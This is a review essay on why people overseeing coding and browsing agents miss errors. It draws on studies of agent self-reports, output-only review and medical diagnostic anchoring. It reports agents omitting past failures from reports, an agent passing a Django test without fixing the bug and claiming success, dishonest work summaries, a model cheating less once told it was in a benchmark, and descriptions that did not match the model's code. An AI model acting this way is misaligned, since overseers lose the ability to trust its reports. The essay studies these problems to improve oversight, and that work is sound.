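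The same lenient model helped match claims to actions for the omission figure. Counting too many matches makes reports look more complete than they are, so the model's leniency doesn't undermine the finding that reports leave out most actions.

### What readers cannot recover

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests which facts about an agent's work a reader can recover. Counting omitted actions, by contrast, gives a routine file read the same weight as a failed test. The agents in the study worked on 37 bug-fixing tasks in four stages: investigate, fix, test, and assess the remaining risks. After each stage, a language model extracted facts from the full record and turned them into questions. Another copy of the model then answered 4,799 of these questions using different parts of the record.

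| What the reader saw | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Latest report only | 2,600 | 23.9% |
| All reports so far | 6,600 | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 25,500 | 73.6% |
| Full record, including the agent's reasoning | 167,400 | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when asked directly, so they could have supplied most of the missing facts, but a reviewer has to know what to ask. Even at the end of the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, readers of the reports scored 35 points lower than readers of the full record.

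A model wrote the questions from the full record, so some are about details no supervisor needs, such as the names of two test scripts. But the gap was still 37 points on a smaller set of questions that did not depend on exact names or commands, and 36 points on questions that two models judged relevant to a supervisor. The overall gap was nearly the same when a second model repeated the whole measurement.

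Past failures were the hardest facts to recover from the reports. On questions about them, readers scored 82 points below the agents' own answers, compared with 64 points below for options the agent had rejected and 29 for risks. The gap for risks may have been smaller because the last stage included explicit questions about them. The reports therefore give reviewers the least help with the events that would point to a wrong turn.

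Some of these failures are harmless to omit. In one run, a command failed while the agent was trying to test the original code for comparison, leaving two files without the agent's changes. The agent restored the changes, repeated the comparison and reported only the final results. An omission in a Django task mattered more. The agent had worked out that, with certain custom user accounts, changing a password and then visiting the site from another device could cause a server error instead of a normal logout. Its reports did not convey this, so someone who read only the reports could not explain the risk.

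Often a report mentions an event but gives too little detail. Two people annotated 195 of the lost facts. One attributed 55% of the lost information to missing detail and 42% to facts the report never mentioned, while the other attributed 59% and 34%. Adding another brief mention made no difference to readers' scores. Adding evidence from the log instead raised scores by 19 points compared with a mention, but the researchers knew the answers when they selected that evidence.

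### Would the missing facts change anything?

Xu and colleagues checked whether a reader could infer each of 286 omitted facts from the reports. The reader could not infer 241 of them (84%).

A language model then played the supervisor and wrote the agent's next instruction. Restoring an omitted fact changed the instruction 72% of the time. But adding a fact the supervisor already knew also changed it 53% of the time, so extra text or chance variation between answers accounted for much of the effect. The difference, averaged by task, was 18.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 28.

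The evidence that the new instructions were better is weaker. The researchers inspected seven of them, and only one explicitly addressed the restored fact. When they let agents continue in 14 pairs of runs, the agent whose supervisor had the fact did better in four pairs and the same in the other ten. Agents had already solved many of the tasks by then, which left little room for improvement. The supervisor was a model, and a person might ignore the extra fact or make more use of it.

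Asking the agent for another summary barely helped. In a separate test, readers of the original reports recovered 1.7% of the omitted facts that could not be inferred.

| Added to the reports | Facts recovered | Median length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary progress summary | 3.1% | 1,573 |
| Summary with fixed headings | 28.1% | 3,184 |
| Summary aimed at failures, facts, progress and environment | 60.2% | 5,694 |
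| The same, kept as short as an ordinary summary | 11.0% | 1,461 |

Asking for specific kinds of information works much better than asking for "a summary", but most of the gain disappears when the text must be short. A user who asks only for failed attempts and untested assumptions might get more useful information in the same space, though Xu and colleagues did not test that request.

### When the output looks complete

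Reviewers can also skip the report and inspect the finished work. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) explains why this sometimes cannot work, no matter how capable the reviewer is.

Suppose an agent delivers a research study without a certain results file. The file is essential under one approved plan and optional under another. A reviewer who sees only the delivered package has to treat both cases alike, because the package is the same in each. Approving the study would be wrong under the first plan and rejecting it would be wrong under the second, so the reviewer can only decline to judge or ask for the plan.

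Missing results raise the same difficulty. If a study was meant to include 24 experimental runs and the agent reports the 20 that finished, those results may be consistent with each other. Only a list of planned runs made in advance shows that four are missing. Those four may have failed for a reason that matters.

Waks and Glocker built eight small study packages, each in a sound version and a version with one planted fault. They asked 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to judge each package separately. When the fault left a contradiction inside the package, such as unequal budgets for two methods that should have had the same budget, 16 to 18 models flagged it. Only two models noticed a missing statement of how the data had been divided, and only one noticed a missing results file.

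No model declared a faulty package sound. When the models did not flag the fault, they nearly always declined to judge, as the instructions told them to do if they lacked information. They also declined on 63 of 144 judgements of sound packages. A simple program with access to the approved plans caught all eight faults, but it also had a rule written for each fault, so the experiment can't show how much of its success came from having the plans rather than from knowing what to look for.

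### When a real test passes

A test that ran is better evidence than a claim that it did, but its result can still mislead. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it, and a *flush* sends it immediately. Calling flush on one kind of Django output had no effect, and the agent had to make it work.

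The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-30B, made every write flush automatically and left the flush command broken. The official test writes some text, calls flush, writes more text, and then checks whether any flush has occurred. The automatic flushes made the test pass, and the agent reported a fix. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before calling flush, the command still did nothing. The patch also introduced a crash for outputs that accept text but have no flush of their own.

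The agent correctly reported that the test had passed, but wrongly inferred from this that the bug was fixed. A reviewer who checked the report against the log would have confirmed the pass, though that inference isn't explicit in either record.

Gao also gave two models records of completed checks and asked for a verdict, the facts behind it, and a statement of what the check established. All 122 verdicts they delivered were correct, so a reviewer who marked only the verdicts would have missed that 16 of the responses got the facts wrong and another 11 claimed more than the check had shown.

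### What developers have measured

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Anthropic also found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much less likely than its predecessors to leave flawed code unreported.

Both claims compare models without giving a rate. According to the Claude Fable 5 system card, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026), a commercial blog, 4.6% of that model's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A rate as high as 65% suggests that the test used situations likely to produce misleading summaries, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for everyday work. If both models took the same test, the difference between them is more informative.

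Accurately reporting completed tasks is also only one part of honesty. In the same September card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to lie when the harm seems low.

Test results may also make a model look better than it is if the model recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The study took a few days, used one environment, and measured cheating rather than reporting. But if reporting changes in the same way, a laboratory's figures will be too optimistic whenever the model can tell it is being tested.

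In a small example from the same experiments, a model's report misled an expert. An automated grader had flagged some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming them, peralice at first blamed bugs in the grader, because the model's descriptions of its work seemed honest. A closer look showed that the code used slightly different numbers from those in the descriptions, which changed what the solutions did.

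## How an early diagnosis biases clinicians and the colleagues who inherit it

Early on, peralice decided the grader was at fault, but later had to abandon that explanation. Medical researchers have studied this kind of mistake by putting a misleading clue or a colleague's wrong diagnosis into a case and counting how many clinicians still reach the right answer. These additions usually lower that number, though researchers disagree about whether the cause is a bad habit of thought, missing knowledge or a reasonable response to misleading evidence.

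### A distracting finding, early or late

Al Essa and colleagues gave 58 medical students 12 written cases based on real patients. In one, a 45-year-old heavy drinker has upper abdominal pain, swollen ankles, shrunken testicles and a liver with an irregular surface. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. But he also had an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, which is a *salient distracting finding*, a detail that attracts attention because doctors associate it strongly with a different disease. A student who focuses on it may diagnose a return of the cancer.

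Every case had three versions, which put the distracting finding at the beginning, put it at the end or left it out. Each student read four cases in each version and never saw the same case twice. The history, the physical examination and the laboratory results appeared on separate screens, and the software timed each one. A correct diagnosis earned one point, and a partly correct diagnosis earned half a point.

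| Distracting finding | Average accuracy | Diagnoses that matched the distraction | Reading time per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 13% | 0.490 seconds |
| At the beginning | 0.11 | 33% | 0.436 seconds |
| At the end | 0.17 | 30% | 0.463 seconds |

Al Essa and colleagues tested whether misleading information makes students close a case too soon or hesitate between competing diagnoses. A distracting finding significantly lowered accuracy whether it appeared early or late, and the difference between the two positions was not significant. Only the early finding significantly shortened reading time, by 11%. Hesitation should have lengthened reading time, so they concluded that the early finding led to premature closure.

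The reading times support this less firmly than the conclusion suggests. The figure for the late finding is exactly halfway between the other two, so the experiment does not show that early and late findings affect reading differently. A late finding also cannot speed up reading on the screens before it. On the last screen, the laboratory results, students in the late condition read fastest (0.449 seconds per word, against 0.538 with no distraction), but the differences on that screen were not significant.

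The instructions may also have encouraged haste. The students were asked to imagine a crowded emergency room near the end of a shift and to work as quickly as they could without losing accuracy, because "the first impression is often correct". Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that this could have made the effects larger.

Reading later evidence quickly doesn't always make a diagnosis less accurate. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022) gave 52 residents (doctors in specialist training) 12 chest-pain cases. Some saw the patient's history first and others saw the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Residents who already knew the history spent 40 seconds on the ECG, compared with 64 for those who saw it first, but the two groups were almost equally accurate. An early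 idea can help clinicians interpret later evidence faster, though it can also lead them to neglect it.

### Habit, evidence or knowledge

Norman argues that a misleading clue would sway any rational system. This applies to the cirrhosis case, because a man who has had cancer is more likely to have it again. Norman had an AI system work through the case using Bayes' rule, and reports that it confirmed the shift towards the wrong diagnosis.

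Al Essa and colleagues also doubt that a habit of thought is the root of the problem. They think people are vulnerable to a misleading clue when they don't know enough about the diseases involved, especially the findings that distinguish diseases that look alike.

These two views are compatible, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose two students start out thinking cirrhosis and returning cancer are equally likely. The first knows the liver signs well and judges them 20 times as likely under cirrhosis as under returning cancer. The second knows them only vaguely and judges them twice as likely. Both judge the old operation five times as likely under returning cancer as under cirrhosis.

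| | Cirrhosis, without the cancer history | Cirrhosis, with it |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 20 to 1, or 95% | 4 to 1, or 80% |
| Second student | 2 to 1, or 67% | 2 to 5, or 29% |

Both students apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but only the second changes diagnosis. A misleading clue can therefore cause errors in people who reason correctly but know too little to outweigh it. Al Essa and colleagues' students averaged only 0.27 without a distraction, so many of them were probably more like the second student than the first.

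The three accounts differ in what they predict.

| Account | Early or late clue | People most at risk | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit of closing early | Early does more harm | Those who stop considering alternatives | Keeping the search open |
| The clue is evidence | No difference | Anyone who sees the clue | More or better evidence |
| Missing knowledge | No firm prediction | Those who cannot tell similar diseases apart | Teaching the differences |

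The experiments disagree on the first prediction. In *Why do doctors make mistakes?*, Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2014) asked 72 residents to diagnose six simple and six complex cases. Distracting findings caused errors when they came early in a case but had no effect near the end. Because this difference depends on the order of the findings, their weight as evidence can't easily explain it. In Al Essa and colleagues' experiment, however, the late finding did harm as well.

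Tio and colleagues found that the order in which residents saw the ECG and the history affected their first diagnosis but not their last. Residents scored 0.49 after seeing only the ECG and 0.73 after seeing only the history. Once they had seen both, the scores were 0.74 and 0.75. The cases were ambiguous but contained no deliberately misleading clues, and an ECG alone gives a doctor much less to go on than a history does. The residents who saw the ECG first started badly mostly because they lacked information, and they used the history once they had it.

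The evidence for the knowledge account comes mostly from one research group. In *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020) studied a related error, in which doctors favour a diagnosis because they have seen it recently. First, 62 residents judged a set of cases, which for some residents included hepatitis and inflammatory bowel disease. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled these diseases but had other causes. Finally, they had up to two seconds per item to decide whether a finding belonged to a given disease. The researchers split the residents into a more and a less knowledgeable half by how well they did on the findings that distinguish similar diseases.

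On the four look-alike cases, the more knowledgeable residents wrongly gave a recently seen diagnosis an average of 0.35 times, compared with 0.97 times for the others. Both groups spent about 79 seconds per case, so the first group's advantage did not come from deliberating longer. But recent exposure had no significant effect on the residents as a whole. Even in the less knowledgeable half, it raised the average number of these errors only from 0.61 to 0.97, just short of significance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that knowledge prevents this error than that knowledge counters a strong bias from recent exposure.

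A stronger test is to assign the knowledge at random. In *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (2020), 91 residents in Brazil practised telling similar diseases apart, with feedback. Each resident trained on either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. A week later the researchers tried to bias all of them. Mamede and colleagues report that the training made the residents less susceptible to the bias. It may have improved their general understanding of the diseases, not only their knowledge of the distinguishing signs.

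### Inheriting a colleague's diagnosis

A distracting finding still leaves the clinician to draw the wrong conclusion. With a referral, someone else has already drawn it.

Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, tested this with a patient simulator, a mannequin that breathes, has a pulse and answers questions through a speaker. The patient was having a heart attack. He said he had phoned his family doctor about chest pain and shortness of breath, and the doctor had sent him to hospital. The researchers randomly varied what the doctor had suspected. In the misleading version, the doctor had suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs.

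| The family doctor's opinion | Students who were correct | Physicians who were correct |
|---|---|---|
| A medical emergency, no diagnosis | 48 of 52 (92%) | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Heart attack | 49 of 52 (94%) | Not tested |
| Pulmonary embolism | 14 of 52 (27%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

The researchers gave students in the misleading version five minutes instead of four, so that they had time to test the family doctor's idea. These students hardly tested it, typically asking one question specific to an embolism and no more questions in total than students who had heard no diagnosis.

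The students could reasonably defer somewhat to the family doctor, since a colleague's opinion is evidence. But the family doctor had only spoken to the patient on the phone, while the students could question and examine him.

Missing knowledge cannot fully explain the students' errors either. Almost all of those who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack. Within the misled group, students who recovered had scored no higher on a test of emergency medicine than those who did not. Misled students were more likely to reach the right diagnosis if they asked what the pain felt like and whether it spread. Yet students who had listed these as typical heart-attack symptoms in an earlier questionnaire were no more likely to ask about them. The questionnaire did not test whether they could tell a heart attack from an embolism, so a lack of that specific knowledge could still explain some of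 the errors.

Physicians were less vulnerable than students, and their routine checks offered further protection, because a doctor with a wrong belief can still order the test that corrects it. Eight of the 23 misled physicians gave a wrong diagnosis, but 21 of the 23 either diagnosed the heart attack or ordered a full ECG, which would probably have revealed it. Only 54% of the misled students did either. The physicians' part of the trial ended early, with just over half the planned number of participants, because the effect on diagnosis was already clear. Trials that stop for this reason tend to overstate the effect.

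### What the residents looked at

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 19 residents to find out what people do with contrary evidence (*Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*). The residents read 12 written cases, each with a provisional diagnosis that supposedly came from a colleague. Half of these diagnoses were wrong. The residents were correct 57% of the time when the provisional diagnosis was right and 20% when it was wrong.

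Two doctors had marked in advance which findings supported only the correct diagnosis and which supported only the incorrect one. Residents who accepted a wrong suggestion did not spend longer on the findings that supported it, which suggests that their errors did not come from looking selectively for confirmation.

| Colleague's suggestion | Resident's answer | Time on findings for the correct diagnosis | Time on findings for the incorrect one | Confidence |
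|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 6.3 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 64% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3.9 | 2.5 | 67% |
| Correct | Correct | 4.0 | 3.2 | 67% |
| Correct | Wrong | 3.9 | 3.4 | 64% |

Residents who revised a wrong suggestion looked longer at the findings that contradicted it. Those who accepted it looked at the same findings for about as long as anyone else, so they had seen the evidence but not used it. In many of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the agent likewise had the contrary evidence in its context but did not mention it.

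The extra looking may not have caused the revisions. Staal and colleagues favour the explanation that residents who knew the disease may have recognised which findings mattered and studied them for that reason. The comparison also includes only 22 successful revisions. Residents were as confident when wrong as when right, which is the more practical result for a supervisor. However, they rated their confidence after finishing all 12 cases, with only the patient's history in front of them.

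An earlier experiment from the same institute found much less harm. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) showed six referral letters to medical students in clinical training. The 39 students in the main analysis scored 0.46 when the letter suggested no diagnosis, 0.57 when it suggested the right one and 0.51 when it suggested a wrong one, but these differences were not significant.

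The researchers suggest that inexperienced people resist wrong suggestions better because they reason more deliberately. Meyer and colleagues' results make this doubtful, since students in their study were misled far more often than physicians. The findings may differ partly because every case in the eye-tracking study came with a suggestion, so its 37-point gap combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

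Both studies paired ovarian torsion with appendicitis. Torsion, a twisted ovary, can look like appendicitis. Of the students who read the referral letters, 17% recognised the torsion without a suggestion, 13% when the letter wrongly suggested appendicitis, and 50% when the letter named torsion. The wrong suggestion hardly lowered the score because few students would have found the diagnosis unaided. Only 12 to 15 students read each version, so these percentages are rough.

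Any suggestion did narrow the students' thinking. They later listed an average of 1.85 possible diagnoses for letters without a suggestion, 1.52 after a correct suggestion and 1.42 after a wrong one. A short list that includes the right diagnosis does no immediate harm, but if the illness then takes an unexpected course, the next doctor has fewer alternatives to consider. This happened with the woman whose doctors passed on only "heart failure".

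It makes sense to defer more to a more reliable source. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues, in *Expertise and Anchoring Bias in Medical Decision Making*, found that 124 medical providers and trainees relied more on an earlier assessment when it came from someone with more expertise. Participants with more training were no less susceptible. Track record seems to matter less than expertise. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, residents did not become more sceptical after a series of wrong suggestions or more trusting after a series of correct ones, though a Bayesian reasoner would have adjusted in both cases.

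### Two words in a triage note

All of these experiments used written cases or a patient simulator. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Ly, Shekelle and Song looked for the same effect in records from 104 American veterans' hospitals. They studied 108,019 emergency visits by people with heart failure who were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism.

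Ly and colleagues studied visits by patients who had already been diagnosed with heart failure. Before a doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded the reason for the visit. Usually this was just the symptom, but in 4.1% of visits the note also mentioned heart failure, which added little to what was already in the record. The researchers compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for differences in the patients' health.

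| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for an embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Had a blood test used to assess heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

In the last row, patients with "heart failure" in the note had about the same 30-day rate of embolism as the other patients. A lower rate would have justified testing them less. Because the rates were similar, Ly and colleagues infer that doctors anchored on the note and found some embolisms late.

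The inference is plausible but uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in 30-day rates runs from 0.23 percentage points lower to 0.36 higher, so the risk could be about a fifth lower in patients whose notes mentioned heart failure. The inference also depends on the assumption that an embolism present at the visit would keep causing symptoms until someone found it. The 30-day figure would not include a patient who died undiagnosed.

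The difference in emergency diagnoses depends on very few patients. The notes mentioned heart failure in about 4,400 visits, and doctors found an embolism during roughly two of them. They would have found about eleven at the rate for the other visits. The evidence on testing is much firmer because it rests on hundreds of tests.

Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure also differed from the others. They had been in hospital for it more often and had fewer known risk factors for an embolism. Adjustment removes only recorded differences, and a nurse may have noticed swollen legs or recognised a patient who often came in with the same problem. Patients who blamed their heart may also have told the doctor directly, in which case their own account, rather than the note, influenced the doctor.

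These possibilities raise Norman's question again. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) points out that anchoring, as psychologists first described it, occurs even when the starting value is an irrelevant one, such as a random number. A nurse's note is relevant, so a doctor who gives it some weight is not necessarily biased. The doctor errs only by giving the note more weight than it deserves, and the hospital records cannot show exactly how much weight it deserves.

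### Recognising bias in hindsight

Experimenters know what they planted in a case, but someone reviewing a real misdiagnosis has to infer what went wrong from the result. Even doctors who know the subject do this badly.

In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?* (2017), Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked through a case and to mark on a list the cognitive biases they saw. They recruited the physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members could be expected to know these biases well. The outcome implied that the diagnosis was right in half of the cases and wrong in the other half.

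The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the outcome implied a correct diagnosis and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also did not agree on which biases were present. Zwaan and colleagues measured agreement on each bias separately and found kappa values from 0.000 to 0.044, practically the level expected by chance.

A bad outcome is some evidence of bad reasoning, so a careful reader who learns of one could justifiably become a little more suspicious. The lack of agreement is harder to defend. If one reader finds anchoring in a case and another finds overconfidence, and neither sees what the other saw, the labels depend more on the readers than on the case. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, though, and clearer ones might have produced more agreement.

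Trained raters can agree that an error occurred without showing that it did any harm. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, two specialists practised on the same ten sessions, then used a questionnaire about specific behaviour, such as whether a junior doctor had considered a full range of diagnoses. They agreed well on every error except overconfidence. In 70 sessions they recorded premature closure 55 times, yet the junior doctors reached the correct diagnosis in 57, so at least 42 of the successful sessions contained premature closure. A reviewer who found it in a failed case could not conclude that it had caused the failure.

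People who annotate failed agent runs face the same difficulty. Once they know that the website ended up outside the repository, the blank reply at step 2 looks like an obvious warning. But nearly all the successful runs that Wang, Huang and colleagues studied contained false claims too. The share of failures that annotators attribute to a false premise would therefore be easier to interpret if we also knew how often they would mark one in successful runs.

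Hiding the outcome would make such a comparison fairer. Annotators could read successful and failed runs mixed together, with the endings removed, and mark the steps they considered unjustified. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* set out the correct diagnostic process for each case before collecting any data. An engineer could do the same for an agent's task by listing in advance the facts the agent needs to establish, such as the current directory, and the step by which it needs them. Restart experiments like those of Shen and colleagues depend even less on hindsight, because they don't rely on a reader to judge where the run went wrong.

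## How people reviewing agents miss errors

Reviewers can rarely restart an agent's run to find out where it went wrong. They have to decide whether to accept the result using only the finished work, the agent's report and perhaps a log. In recent experiments, reviewers in this position missed roughly half of the errors or more. Older research on juries and memory suggests that they may miss errors partly because the agent's account is coherent, but the experiments with agents give only limited support for that explanation.

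### Why a coherent account persuades

The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors arrange the evidence into a story and choose the verdict that fits it best. In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1988), they gave students the evidence from a murder trial and asked for a verdict. According to OnFiction's *juries and stories* (2011), students who voted guilty later recalled more of the 119 items of evidence that belonged to the prosecution's story. They also claimed to remember items they had never seen but that followed from that story. Those who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story.

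This may simply be because people remember whatever fits a verdict they have already reached. Pennington and Hastie therefore ran a second experiment, with 130 students, and changed the order of the evidence. *Story order* follows the events as they happened. *Witness order* follows the original trial, where each witness covers scattered parts of the events.

| Prosecution evidence | Defence evidence | Guilty verdicts |
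|---|---|---|
| Story order | Witness order | 78% |
| Witness order | Witness order | 63% |
| Story order | Story order | 59% |
| Witness order | Story order | 31% |

All four groups heard the same evidence, and only its order differed. With about 32 students in each group, the percentages are imprecise, but a 47-point gap is much too large to be chance. Story order helped whichever side used it when the other side did not. It did not generally favour conviction, since the conviction rate was about 60% when both sides used the same order.

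Someone reading an agent's self-report may face a similar imbalance. The report presents the case for accepting the work as a story in which each step leads to the next, while the case against it is scattered through the log among routine steps. The comparison is loose, because a log is already in chronological order and the students heard two sides of a dispute.

People also reassess individual pieces of evidence as they approach a verdict. In *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999), Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon had college students rate arguments in isolation, such as whether an internet message board is more like a newspaper or a telephone network. The students then read about a software company that was suing an investor over a message he had posted, gave a verdict, and rated the arguments again. They now agreed more with the arguments for the side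 they had chosen, including arguments that had no logical connection with each other. They also misremembered their first ratings as closer to their final ones than they had been.

People who read the same case drew opposite conclusions about its arguments, which is hard to explain by what they learned from the text alone. Similarly, a reviewer who has nearly decided that a website is finished might come to see blank output from Git as normal, and later remember having always seen it that way.

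Corrections do not fully undo a first account. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message attributed the fire to oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers remembered the correction, yet many still used the paint and gas to explain details such as the thick smoke. The effect was the same whether the correction came immediately or much later, so it did not arise simply because readers had already drawn too many conclusions from the false message. Readers relied on the false explanation much less when they were given evidence of another cause, such as arson.

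Some of these readers may have doubted the correction, which would make their answers more reasonable. Still, the result suggests that telling a reviewer "the tests did not really pass" may help less than explaining what happened instead. In the wrong-directory run, telling the reviewer that the agent never entered the repository would both correct the false claim and explain everything that followed.

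### Defects that pass the checks

Participants in these experiments read written evidence about events they could not investigate, whereas a person reviewing code can run it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people use that opportunity. Each of 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a *silent defect*, which the automatic checks did not catch, and in the remaining two it failed the checks and a comment exposed the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

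Participants readily identified the visible failures because they could not hand over the code until it passed. They found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not have revealed the defect, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, although that was a sensible test. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should then be zero.

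Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got. Their counts divide the 43 unresolved defects as follows.

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added only generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

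In two thirds of these tasks, the participant never tested anything specific to the requirements. Participants produced revealing evidence in 35 tasks altogether and understood it in 30 of them. They misread it in the other five, and only those cases resemble lock-in. The cases with only generic checks are closer to premature closure, since participants stopped looking before they had any contrary evidence to weigh. The residents in the eye-tracking study, by contrast, had looked at the contradictory findings but did not use them.

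One generic check was to ask the agent to "check" its code, which left the agent to decide what could be wrong. One participant, by contrast, noticed that the supplied example never tested the requirement that the code ignore capital letters. The participant tested it, and the code failed.

Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying which defects they had missed. In the first round of three tasks, it averaged 4.30 when they had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other, thoroughness averaged 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. But they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding the defect could have made them feel more thorough. Participants also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8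 on those where they missed it, but some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with agentic tools made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the trend fits the medical evidence that knowledge of the subject protects against misleading clues.

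After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions had really worked. Their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely than before to make extra checks, but when they did check, they understood the defect more often. Their confidence hardly changed. By then they also knew that the tasks could contain traps, which few people reviewing everyday work would assume.

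A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The overall resolution rate of 39% is also not a reliable guide to code review in general, because the rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task.

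### One run, two displays

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Its work is longer than a small Python function and harder to rerun. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used the agent's ordinary display, which lists its steps with summaries in between. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent had failed to find the child price and estimated it, which only three participants noticed. In another task, the agent wrote that an online shopping cart contained three items, and a participant believed it, but the cart contained two. This is one of the few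 recorded cases of an agent's own account misleading a person.

For the second study, the researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions, a *citation* summary explained the answer with links to evidence, and a *specification* listed the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

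| Summary | Wrong answers judged properly | Right answers judged properly |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% |
| Citation | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | 65% | 100% |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Participants did worst with the flowchart, which showed the process most prominently. This fits the idea that a sensible sequence of steps persuades people even when one of the steps went wrong. But each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the flowchart may have had the errors that were hardest to spot. And the percentages for wrong answers are each based on 23 judgements.

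The third study removed that difficulty by showing the same runs in two displays. One was close to the ordinary display. The other added the list of requirements and assumptions, marked whether the agent had met each requirement, and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. The marks were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly wrote that it had met a requirement, the display marked that requirement as met.

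| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published averages.) Participants caught no more errors with the new display. Their accuracy rose slightly, but only because they rejected fewer correct answers. They found errors faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271, but were more confident when they were wrong.

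With so few participants, the effects on speed and confidence are uncertain. The confidence interval for the increase in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for faster error-finding includes zero. Participants could also use a web browser and often did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Even so, a column of green check marks that repeats the agent's claims gives reviewers no new evidence, so it would be worrying if the check marks made them more confident.

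In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a more encouraging result with a different display. They showed 20 regular users of AI agents a replay of a completed run. In one condition, participants saw a chat window with the prompt, a progress checklist and the agent's output. In the other, they could also open a graph of the steps, which another program had built from the execution trace. Participants judged the run correctly in 7 of 23 sessions with the chat alone and in 15 of 23 with the graph available.

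| Error in the run | Chat alone | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
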